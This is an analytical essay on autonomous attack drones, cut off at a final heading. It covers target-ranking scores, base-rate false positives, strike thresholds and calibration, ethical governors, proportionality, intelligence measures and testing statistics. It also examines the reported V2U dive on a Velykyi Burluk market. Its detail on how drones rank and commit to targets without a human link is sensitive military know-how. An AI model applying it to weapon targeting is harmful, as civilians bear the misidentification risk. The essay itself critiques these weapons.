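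None of these accounts gives the scale or explains how the program combined value with confidence, and these details could change which object a drone attacks. Suppose planners give an engineering vehicle a value of 10 and an ordinary army truck a value of 2, and the program multiplies value by confidence. An object that scores 0.5 as an engineering vehicle gets 5 points, while a truck that scores 0.99 gets just under 2. The program would then choose the first object, even though that identification is as likely to be wrong as right. A ranking also has a top entry even when every object on it is a civilian car, so the decision whether to attack at all needs a separate test.

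A pilot stood by during the ALMA flight and the drone had a continuous connection, according to TechRadar. Tom's Hardware has "zero external comms" in its headline and reports that the mission did not need communication. Both can be right if the drone had a link but did not use it. Scaleout makes a narrower claim than the headline, of autonomy without *reliance* on continuous radio links. ALMA therefore flew in January as a supervised autonomous weapon. The flight is good evidence that a small drone can detect, rank and attack targets with its own computer. It is weaker evidence of how the same drone would behave if nobody could intervene, because the standby pilot would have dealt with any dangerous mistake.

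The setting also made the program's task easier. The accounts mention "objects" and "potential threats" but no civilian vehicles or people among them, so the drone was apparently choosing the best of several acceptable targets. NATO's accelerator for defence startups gave a Scaleout project only 100,000 euros, along with training and access to test sites. Tom's Hardware reports no NATO order for the weapon and no use in combat.

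### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Outside a test range, most of the vehicles a drone sees may be civilian, so many of those it flags as military may be civilian too. Suppose an area has 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, and a detector finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian ones. On average, it would flag 9.5 military vehicles and 19.8 civilian ones. Only about 10 of the 29 or so flagged vehicles would be military.

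So two flags in three are wrong, although the detector rarely misclassifies any single vehicle. Civilian vehicles are so common in this area that even a small error rate produces more false flags than there are military vehicles. Statisticians call the share of military vehicles the *base rate*, and people tend to forget it when they hear that a detector is "95 per cent accurate". In the next table, the detector stays the same and only the traffic changes.

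| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

The same software could therefore perform fairly well over an evacuated front line and very badly over a market town, so whoever chooses the search area also determines which row of the table applies.

A drone can look at a vehicle more than once, but the looks are not independent. A tractor that resembles a rocket launcher in one frame of video still resembles it a fraction of a second later, for the same reasons. If the looks were independent, requiring two flags in a row would leave about 9 military vehicles and, on average, 0.4 civilian ones, so about 96 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. Requiring a third would raise that above 99.9 per cent. Looking from another direction, or with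 another kind of sensor, gives more new information than a hundred further frames from the same camera, though less than a truly independent look.

### When is a strike worth the risk?

A program that has flagged an object still needs a rule for whether to attack, and decision theory has a simple one. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *g* the gain from a correct strike and *c* the cost of a wrong one. Holding fire counts as zero. A strike then has an expected value of

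*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

and this is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *g*). If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a correct strike is good, then *c* = 99*g* and the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. If a wrong strike is only nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.9.

No public evidence suggests that any weapon in service calculates *c* and *g*. Such weapons may simply attack when the confidence score reaches a fixed cut-off. An overseer can still use the formula to work out how a given cut-off weighs a wrong strike against a correct one. A cut-off of 0.8 implies that a wrong strike is four times as bad as a correct one is good, since 0.8 divided by 0.2 is 4, while a cut-off of 0.5 implies that the harm and the benefit are equal. The cut-off therefore works as a judgement about the value of civilian lives, even if the engineer who set it didn't think of it that way.

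In the valley with 10 military vehicles, a flag alone is right 32 per cent of the time, far below the 0.99 threshold. To reach it, the detector would have to cut its false flags from 2 per cent of civilian vehicles to about one in 10,000 while still finding 95 per cent of the military ones. Even where half the vehicles are military, a flag is right 98 per cent of the time, just short of the threshold.

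The formula is a way of thinking about risk and has no legal force. Under the law of war, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and no military gain, however large, can justify aiming at a civilian. The law also sets no numerical threshold for doubt. The formula is limited, too, because *p* concerns only the target. Even when the target is certainly a tank, there may be civilians beside it.

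#### What happens when the scores are wrong

The rule requires a probability, but the program has only a score. The score can be used as a probability only if the detector is well *calibrated*, meaning that objects with a score of 0.9 are what the program labels them nine times in ten.

Suppose a program with a threshold of 0.99 finds an object that scores 0.995. If 99.5 per cent of objects with this score are military, the expected result is 0.995*g* − 0.005 × 99*g*, a gain of 0.5*g*. If only 90 per cent of them are military, the expected result is 0.9*g* − 0.1 × 99*g*, a loss of 9*g*. In 100 such strikes, the weapon would follow its cautious rule correctly every time and still hit, on average, 10 civilian vehicles along with 90 military ones.

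Overconfidence of this kind is common in image recognition. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues found that newer image classifiers were more accurate than older, smaller ones but gave confidence scores that were too high. They removed much of this error with a simple adjustment fitted on a separate set of labelled images.

The images used for the adjustment have to resemble what the weapon will meet. If developers test the detector in the table above on a collection in which half the vehicles are military, 98 per cent of its flags will be right, and they may set its scores accordingly. Over the valley, only 32 per cent of its flags are right, although the detector itself is no worse than before. Changes in scenery also make detectors less reliable. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says that a model trained in a desert will not work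 well in a city, TecnoAndroid reports.

Developers who get pictures back from the field can notice that scores of 0.995 are wrong one time in ten, and correct them. A one-way drone without a modem sends back no pictures, so its makers may spend months launching drones whose scores are too high. Raising the cut-off to 0.999 does not fix this unless somebody has checked that objects with that score are military more than 99 per cent of the time.

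### Which risks do weapons in service weigh?

Reports most often describe software that weighs the value of a target and the chances of a successful attack. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, describes small Ukrainian swarms that "decide among themselves which will attack first and when". The decisions it describes are about the order and timing of attacks. CSIS found only small-scale swarming experiments in its own study, so accounts differ on how far swarming has developed. CSIS also says recognition software detects some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, which reduces the risk of wasting a drone.

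Ukrainian specialists have also reported Russian long-range drones that manoeuvre to escape interceptors. The drones may be reacting to something their sensors detected, or they may be following a weaving course that planners loaded before take-off. A drone assesses danger only if it is reacting to its sensors, and even then it assesses only the danger to itself.

There is no comparable evidence that such weapons weigh harm to civilians. Public accounts of the V2U, the Molniya and the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia describe navigation, recognition and the final dive, but not a program that counts people near the target, estimates the reach of the blast or gives up an attack because of bystanders. Militaries keep their software secret, so a weapon could have such a function without outsiders knowing. But a government would probably publicize a feature that answered its critics, and Ukrainian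 investigators who have read code from recovered Russian drones have not reported finding one.

The figures that developers and soldiers quote measure how often drones reach their targets, not whether the targets were the right ones or who was next to them. CSIS reports a large improvement from autonomous navigation, which raises the share of successful engagements from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. According to the same study, Ukrainian forces expect such drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than at an exact point. In a town, a radius that would be reasonable in a field may include neighbouring homes.

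In *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025), engineer Zena Assaad and lawyer Jessica Dorsey see this as a general pattern. They write that designers rarely build safeguards for proportionality or estimates of collateral damage into military AI, so systems risk being optimised for technical performance rather than legal compliance. They mainly discuss software that recommends targets to human staff, who can still object. If safeguards are rare even there, their absence from an expendable drone is not surprising.

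### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known proposal for building restraint into the weapon, in work for the US Army that he published from 2007. He called the mechanism an "ethical governor", after the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. When the robot's ordinary software proposes an action that involves lethal force, the governor examines it before any weapon can fire.

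The governor first compares the situation with a set of written constraints drawn from the law of war and the mission's orders. Some constraints forbid an attack, for example on a hospital. Others require one, for example on a particular kind of target inside a designated zone. The governor allows force only if no prohibition applies and at least one requirement calls for it, so a robot with no instructions covering a situation does not fire. In the second stage, the governor estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and way of using it, and compares that harm with the military importance that people have assigned to the target. It picks an option that achieves the purpose with the least harm, or blocks the attack if none is acceptable.

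Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan tested the idea in simulation and described the results in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). One scenario followed a real event in Afghanistan in 2006, when an American drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a cemetery and US forces held their fire. The simulated governor also blocked the attack, because its constraints protected cemeteries. The test showed that software can apply such a rule consistently once it has the facts, which were supplied in the simulation. A real drone would have to know its own position and either recognise the cemetery or carry a correct map of it.

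Arkin's case for the governor rests on a comparison with soldiers. He cited an army survey in Iraq in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property without need. He argued that a robot has no anger or wish for revenge, and that it can wait until it is surer of its target because it need not protect its own life. The last point is the strongest, since a frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car because waiting could kill him, while the loss of a drone costs only money. But expendable machines have this advantage only if their designers make them wait, and the reported features discussed above serve to complete the attack.

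His design also let an operator overrule the governor after formally accepting responsibility for doing so. Without a communications link, an operator cannot do this, and the weapon relies only on the written constraints and the detector's output. A governor that forbids attacks on ambulances will not protect an ambulance that the detector has labelled a truck with a score of 0.995.

### Automatic pauses

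A more modest idea is a warning system that can pause an attack when it detects a risk to civilians. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study-group paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes such systems, which analyse movement and patterns of daily life to detect civilians passing through and recognise symbols such as those on humanitarian sites. The passage does not name a weapon that carries one.

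A pause is easier to defend than Arkin's second stage because the program doesn't have to balance anything. It needs to detect people or a protected symbol, and it can stop if in doubt. False alarms make the attacker miss some opportunities, but that is the better way to be wrong. A designer can also set a very low threshold for detecting civilians and a very high one for attacking, so that uncertainty leads to restraint in both cases.

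The camera will miss some people, such as a family in a cellar or someone who walks around the corner two seconds before impact. An empty street on video is not evidence that the buildings are empty. A pause also works only if the weapon can do something other than strike. A loitering drone can circle and try again, but one that is already in a steep dive with little battery left has to crash somewhere. Opponents would also learn what makes the drones turn away, and some would be tempted to paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. This is illegal, but commanders who have seen it happen may ask for the pause to be switched off.

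### Can a program judge proportionality?

The deeper objection is that no score can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as the rule of proportionality requires, because the two have no common unit. *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), by the British computer scientist Noel Sharkey, separates an easy problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and angle of attack that will do the least harm around a given target. Software can help with this choice, which takes up much of the second stage of Arkin's governor. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth any civilian deaths at all, which depends on the commander's plans, the state of the battle and a moral judgement.

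Assaad and Dorsey write that building proportionality safeguards into a system is arguably not technically possible. They also write that the commander must weigh military advantage against civilian harm, whatever technology carries out the attack.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, military lawyers by background who defend autonomous weapons, pointed out in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that armed forces already estimate civilian casualties with a formal method based on the weapon, the target and the surroundings. They accepted that military advantage is harder to calculate because it depends on context. But they argued that people could set a conservative limit in advance on the civilian harm they would accept for each type of target. The program would then only have to check its estimate against that limit. On this view, a person rather than the machine makes the moral judgement when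 setting the limit.

This answers part of the objection, but it fails when a target's value changes after launch. A bridge may be a valuable target while an enemy column is approaching it and almost worthless once the column has crossed, though it looks the same from the air. A commander with a link to the drone could then lower the limit or call off the strike, but without a link the drone still applies the limit set before launch. The limit's usefulness also depends on the accuracy of the estimate that the program compares with it, and the drones that investigators have described are not known to make such an estimate.

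Another reply is that people judge proportionality badly as well. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian harm. If the experts disagree, critics can hardly demand that a machine find the right answer. But the disagreement also makes a machine harder to train, because there is no agreed set of correct decisions for it to learn from. A developer would have to choose whose judgements to train it on, and every copy of the weapon would then apply those judgements in every attack.

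A third position avoids the dispute by leaving the whole judgement to the commander, who decides before launch whether attacking a certain kind of target, in a certain area and for a certain time, could cause excessive harm. This is plausible for a weapon that attacks radars in an empty desert or submarines in deep water, where a commander can be fairly sure that few civilians are present and that this will still be true in an hour. The judgement is much harder over a populated area, where the commander would have to foresee which of several hundred vehicles the program might pick and who would be near it at that moment, and know how often a score of 0.995 is wrong.

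## How can the intelligence of a machine that does not talk be measured?

Most well-known tests of machine intelligence depend on language. In the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, human judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with a person, and the machine passes if they cannot reliably tell which is which. Developers test chatbots in a similar way, by marking their answers to written questions. A drone that takes in camera images and moves its control surfaces produces no text to judge, so testers have to watch what it does or examine its program.

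A machine that does not talk cannot take the Turing test. This matters less than it might seem, because the test mostly measures how well a machine imitates people. A machine can improve its chances of passing by making typing errors and pretending to be slow at arithmetic. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) mentions a human contestant who failed the test because a judge thought nobody could know that much about Shakespeare.

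### Intelligence, competence and autonomy

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed many earlier definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a rat or a program. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Deep Blue was highly competent at one task but had very little intelligence by this definition.

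Autonomy is separate from intelligence, because it concerns only whether a machine acts unaided. A simple naval mine is autonomous, since it can wait for months and explode under a passing ship without anyone's help. But nobody would call it intelligent, because it does one thing under one condition. A remotely piloted drone can have no autonomy and still be part of a very intelligent system, since a person is flying it.

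eVTOL News, an aviation publication, argues that autonomy does not come in degrees and that a system performs a given task either under supervision or autonomously. By this definition, a drone without an antenna is completely autonomous in flight, whether its program is sophisticated or crude. So when an analyst calls the V2U "fully autonomous", readers learn about its operator link but not about its intelligence.

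A single success is also poor evidence of intelligence. In a thought experiment by Legg and Hutter, a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?". Each "yes" wins the note, so an intelligent player soon says yes every time. The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. In the same way, a drone with a bad program could get a good result by destroying an ammunition truck that it mistook for a tank.

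### A measure that covers every possible environment

Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula. An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ(*π*), is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*. The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent, which they treat as a rule. Given everything that the agent has perceived and done so far, the rule gives its next action, or the probability of each possible action.
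- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives what the agent perceives next and how much reward it receives.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

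One of their example environments is a game with two coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one. With biased coins, an agent that counts the results and adjusts its guess will do better. The same framework can describe chess, a maze or a search for tanks. It needs no language, because the agent learns from the reward how well it is doing.

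The term 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) halves an environment's weight with each additional bit of complexity, so simple environments count for more. If there were only two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 10, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned half the possible reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one would score 1/16. A specialist that earned nothing in the simple environment and all the possible reward in the complex one would score 1/1,024, which is 64 times less. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

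They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well, on average, in a test that gives simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. War gives a practical reason to share that doubt, since an enemy who builds decoys is trying to make the simplest hypothesis wrong.

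Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and others never stop, and no general method can tell them apart. There are also infinitely many environments. The shortest program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the choice between simple, natural languages to make little difference.

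A tester can approximate the universal intelligence measure by generating random programs, having an agent play each one as a game, and averaging the agent's scores. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype of such a test and used it to compare several artificial agents. The method suits programs that can learn any game from its rewards. A drone's recognition software accepts only camera images and usually stops learning before launch, so it would fail nearly all the games.

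The measure also leaves the choice of goal to whoever defines the reward. If the reward is one point for each vehicle hit, a drone earns full points for destroying a row of parked family cars. An agent could have a very high Υ without avoiding harm to civilians, unless the test environments deducted points for such harm.

### Rating the mission, the surroundings and the independence

Engineers who buy and build robots need a measure they can apply to a particular machine. From 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology brought together government laboratories, military users and contractors to agree on one. The resulting framework, described in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), rates an uncrewed system on three axes.

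*Mission complexity* includes time limits, required precision, cooperation with other systems, rules of engagement and the presence of an adversary. *Environmental complexity* includes terrain, weather, light, moving objects, radio interference and aids such as satellite positioning. *Human independence* depends on how much of the sensing, analysis, planning and decision-making the machine does itself. Raters score many items for each axis and combine them into a weighted average.

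The group added the first two axes because independence alone gives misleading ratings. A washing machine needs no help during a wash, but Huang and colleagues note that this doesn't make it highly autonomous. Its task is simple and the inside of the drum is predictable. The simple mine would get a similar rating. A V2U without a modem would rate much higher for its environment, since it flies low over changing terrain where jammers block satellite signals. Its mission is fairly simple if it follows a stored route and dives at the first match.

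Removing a drone's antenna doesn't by itself make the drone more independent under ALFUS, which defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to reach its assigned goals. A drone that crashes when it loses its signal receives no human help, but it lacks the abilities that would replace that help. A weapon that cannot report to anyone also lacks communication, one of the abilities that ALFUS counts.

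Raters could also average the three axes into one number, though the group thought this would probably be too simple. If each axis runs from 0 to 10, a drone that scores 9 for independence, 3 for its mission and 6 for its environment averages 6, the same as one that scores 6 on every axis. The first might be a crude weapon that nobody can stop, and the second a capable one that an operator supervises for much of its flight. An overseer would want to know about this difference before a launch, and the average does not show it.

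ALFUS is more useful for comparing a machine's abilities with those its mission requires. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between the two, and that some risk remains even without a gap. The same drone can have a small gap over an empty training range and a large one over a market town. The framework was still unfinished in 2007, and the group called measuring these abilities an open issue. Its scope includes "unattended munitions" but excludes missiles, rockets and artillery, so a one-way attack drone could be either included or excluded.

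### Tests borrowed from animal research

Psychologists who study animals have long worked with subjects that can't follow spoken instructions or explain themselves. They set up a situation, reward certain behaviour with food and see what the animal does. Legg and Hutter note that an animal may fail because it hasn't understood the task, even if it could do it. The choice of sense also matters, since rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell. Testing a heat-sensing drone with colour photographs would be a similar mistake.

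*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) brought these methods to software. A program controls a simulated animal in a three-dimensional arena and earns rewards by reaching food among walls, ramps and other obstacles. The arena's designers wanted to test abilities such as intuitive physics, simple causal reasoning and *object permanence*, which means behaving as though an object still exists when it is out of sight.

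The full set of tests has ten levels, each with 30 tasks in three variants, for a total of 900 tests. At one level, the food is partly hidden behind fixed obstacles. At another, the program can see that part of the arena holds no food and has to infer that the food is elsewhere. The eighth level tests object permanence and working memory by hiding rewards behind obstacles. Developers in the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics competition had to submit their programs without seeing the tests, so they couldn't train the programs on the exact tasks.

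Even the best entrants passed fewer than half the tests. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave some of the tests to children aged six to ten. The children and the programs did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children were clearly better at taking detours, working out where food must be by elimination and remembering hidden objects. Both groups did badly at using tools.

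*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) put large language models in control of the simulated animal. It compared them with the ten best competition entrants and 59 children on 40 tasks, four from each level. The models could complete tasks without special training, but the children outperformed them. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment does show that testers can use actions alone to assess a program that talks fluently.

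Object permanence matters to anyone standing near a drone's target. Suppose a woman crosses a street and steps behind a parked van. A program that analyses each video frame separately would then have no record of her and would treat the street as empty, while one that keeps track of her could hold its fire. A tester could check this by playing such a scene to a recovered or borrowed drone, after first confirming that the drone holds its fire when a pedestrian is visible.

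Passing one test isn't enough, though, because a simple trick can produce the right behaviour. A program that always heads for where it last saw the food will find food behind a screen, but it will fail if the food rolls on behind a second screen. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), a later paper on an expanded version of the arena, encourages researchers to copy classic animal experiments and then change the design to separate possible explanations for the behaviour.

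*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes a systematic way to infer an agent's abilities from its performance. The team wrote 30 artificial agents of four types for a set of object-permanence tests. Some had real object permanence but one serious weakness, such as poor navigation. Others, which the paper calls "fraudsters", used sophisticated behaviour that looked like object permanence without having it. The method uses the features of each task, such as the distance to the reward and whether it is hidden, to estimate which abilities would best explain the agent's successes and failures. This helps separate agents that a plain average could score the same. An agent that fails only when the reward is far away probably has trouble with navigation, while one that fails whenever the reward is hidden probably has trouble with object permanence.

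These are tests of simulated animals in a simulated arena, and no public source describes their use on a weapon. They also require the program's owner to let others run it hundreds of times.

### Dogfights as an examination

Armed forces more often assess a program by its performance at a military task. The best-known example is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon research agency. The American company Heron Systems first finished ahead of seven other companies. In August 2020, its program then defeated an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" in all five dogfights, according to DARPA (2020). Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors.

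This is strong evidence of competence at simulated dogfighting, but the program had help that no aircraft gets in war. Aviation Today (2020) reports that Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event, called the program's aim "superhuman" but noted that it had perfect information about the state of both aircraft. It never had to find its opponent or work out from a blurred image how fast the other plane was turning. It also didn't have to decide whether to attack, because the only other aircraft was the enemy. For a drone searching a town, identifying the target is most of the problem. Five fights were also too few to show how often a program makes a rare mistake.

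DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports 12 test flights in December 2022, in which AI programs fought simulated opponents at close quarters and beyond visual range. DARPA (2023) quotes a participant who said the team met no major problems but saw differences from the simulations. Those differences are a good reason to test in a real aircraft, since a simulator score may partly reflect the simulator's errors.

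In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these flights the first such tests in the air. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. An officer quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The Pentagon did not announce who won.

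Edwards Air Force Base reports totals of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. Because the engineers were improving the program as they went, the flights did not all test the same version, and a good result near the end is weak evidence of how well the first version flew. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch the AI off. They reportedly never had to, which is encouraging, but the flights were still supervised, as the ALMA demonstration was.

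DARPA's programme also measured how much pilots trusted the AI during flights with L-29 training jets, while the pilots concentrated on managing the wider battle. Trust scores measure the pilot's attitude, so they can't replace a record of the program's mistakes. A pilot may trust an unreliable program after a lucky week or distrust a reliable one.

### Morgan's canon

In war, observers rarely get a controlled test. They see a drone do something that looks clever and have to guess what produced it. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan faced the same problem with stories about clever animals. In 1894 he proposed a rule, now called *Morgan's canon*, that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one can account for it.

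Morgan's dog, a fox terrier called Tony, could open a garden gate by putting his head through the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched him learn this. Tony first lifted the latch by accident, while putting his head through the railings in various places to look at the road, and he took weeks to do it reliably. Trial and error was enough to explain the skill, but a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that Tony understood latches. Observers of most drone attacks also see only the final performance and not how the machine came to do it.

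Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, appeared to do sums by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was responding to small movements that people made unconsciously when Hans reached the right number. The questioner was supplying the intelligence, just as a hidden pilot would be if they were flying an apparently autonomous drone.

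Under Morgan's canon, an observer starts with the simpler explanation, but the canon can't prove that explanation true. Morgan later added that an observer may credit an animal with a higher ability if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. For a drone, such evidence could come from its code or from controlled tests.

### Seven drones over Velykyi Burluk

The V2U's most discussed attack was at Velykyi Burluk, a village in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. On 24 May 2025, the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had formed a circle above the village and then dived. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes this as an attempted strike on cars and people in the marketplace. Long War Journal reported that the drones had apparently detected vehicles near a branch of Nova Poshta, a parcel company, and people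 at a nearby market. The drones reportedly used colours on their wings to identify one another and stay in formation.

Bondar writes that the drones left a planned mission after detecting the vehicles and civilians, and sees this as a sign that the group was making decisions. But a witness on the ground could only have seen the drones circle and dive. It is an interpretation to say that they "noticed" something, or that they changed their plan, unless somebody recovered the plan. At least four explanations fit what a witness could have seen.

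Planners may have stored the market's coordinates before launch. An ordinary autopilot can circle a point until the other aircraft arrive and then dive. Russian forces had attacked the centre of the village about three weeks earlier, injuring two women and starting a fire that spread over 2,000 square metres (Petrenko, 2025, *Large-scale fire starts in Kharkiv Oblast due to Russian attack*). Drones hit a market there on 22 July (Balachuk, 2025, *Russians hit Velykyi Burluk in Kharkiv Oblast with drones*). These repeated attacks make a stored location only slightly more plausible, because it isn't known whether either involved V2Us, and a busy village centre would also keep attracting drones that search for vehicles.

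The drones may have been searching the area when their software detected a cluster of objects that it classified as vehicles. John Hardie suggests in Long War Journal that the software may have been unable to tell civilian targets from military ones, or that its makers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. Sam Cranny-Evans, writing in Calibre Defence, thinks a drone could recognise armoured vehicles quite easily but would struggle to tell that soldiers were using a civilian car unless it saw them get in.

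V2Us of that period could connect to an operator through Ukraine's mobile phone network, so someone watching the video might have seen the cars and chosen them. Flying seven drones by hand would have taken several pilots, but one pilot could have steered a leader while the others followed its wing markings.

The drone may have made a real choice, in the sense that its programs compared several possible targets, or the option of continuing the mission, and picked the market because it scored highest. This kind of choice requires the drone's action to depend on a comparison between alternatives, but it doesn't require consciousness.

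The circle and the coloured wings don't show whether the drones make decisions as a group. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds will flock convincingly, without any of them having a plan for the flock, if each follows three rules: avoid collisions, match the speed and direction of nearby birds, and stay close to them. Similar rules might explain why the V2Us Bondar describes scatter when air defences destroy one of the group and then regroup. Seven drones that each kept a coloured wing in view could also hold a formation without deciding together what to attack.

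The explanations do make different predictions about what would have happened if the circumstances had been slightly different.

| Explanation | If the market had been empty | If the phone network had been down | Record that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset location | The drones still dive there | They still dive | The market's coordinates in the stored mission |
| Vehicle detector | They keep searching | They still dive | A "vehicle" detection just before the dive, and no such coordinates |
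| Person on the link | The person probably picks something else | No dive, unless the software takes over | Steering commands received through the network |
| Real choice | They pick the next-best option | They still dive | Scores for several options, with the highest one attacked |

The most informative single observation would be a time-stamped log from one of the seven drones, showing its stored mission, what its program detected and any commands it received before the dive. Even this might not distinguish a program that attacks whatever it detects from one that chooses between targets, because both logs would show a detection followed by an attack. A tester with a working copy of the software could distinguish them by showing it a lone car and then a crowded car park, and repeating the test in the opposite order. A program that attacks the first match will pick a different target each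 time. If the program picks the car park in both orders, it is comparing the two.

No such log or test is public, so Morgan's canon is the best available guide. It counts against a group decision, because a stored route, an ordinary detector and a rule for following coloured wings would explain everything that witnesses reported. It doesn't help us choose between a preset location and a human pilot, since neither explanation requires the drone to have any mental ability. The simpler explanation is no more comforting for the people at the market, because a drone that dives at any group of vehicles needs very little intelligence to kill them and can't recognise that they are shoppers.

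## How much can testing before use show?

Suppose an armed drone picks a wrong target once in every 1,000 flights, and a person watching through its camera stops nine in ten of those mistakes. Only one flight in 10,000 then ends in a wrong strike. Nobody can stop mistakes on a drone without a communication link, so to make it equally safe, developers would have to make its program ten times more reliable and confirm this before launch. The difference would be smaller if supervisors caught fewer mistakes, and real supervisors may catch far fewer than nine in ten.

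### What a clean record proves

Testers can calculate how much a run of successes shows about a program's failure rate. If a program fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A program that fails 1 per cent of the time therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

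The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. One failure in *n* trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed, no failures | Trials needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
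| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The last row applies to the valley described earlier. For 99 per cent of its flags to be correct there, a detector could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in 10,000. To support a claim that it meets this limit, testers would have to show it 30,000 civilian vehicles without one false flag.

Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of testing in any field. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that such cars cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

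The trials also have to be independent. A test collection of 30,000 pictures of the same 50 lorries is closer to 50 trials than to 30,000, and 50 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 6 per cent (3/50). Splitting the trials among different conditions also weakens the result. If testers spread 300 flights without a failure evenly over ten kinds of weather and terrain, they have 30 flights in each, so they can claim only that the failure rate in fog, for example, is below 10 per cent.

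Testers must also decide what counts as a failure. If they record only whether the drone hit the truck, they will count a hit as a success even when the drone ignored a pedestrian beside the truck.

### When the battlefield differs from the test

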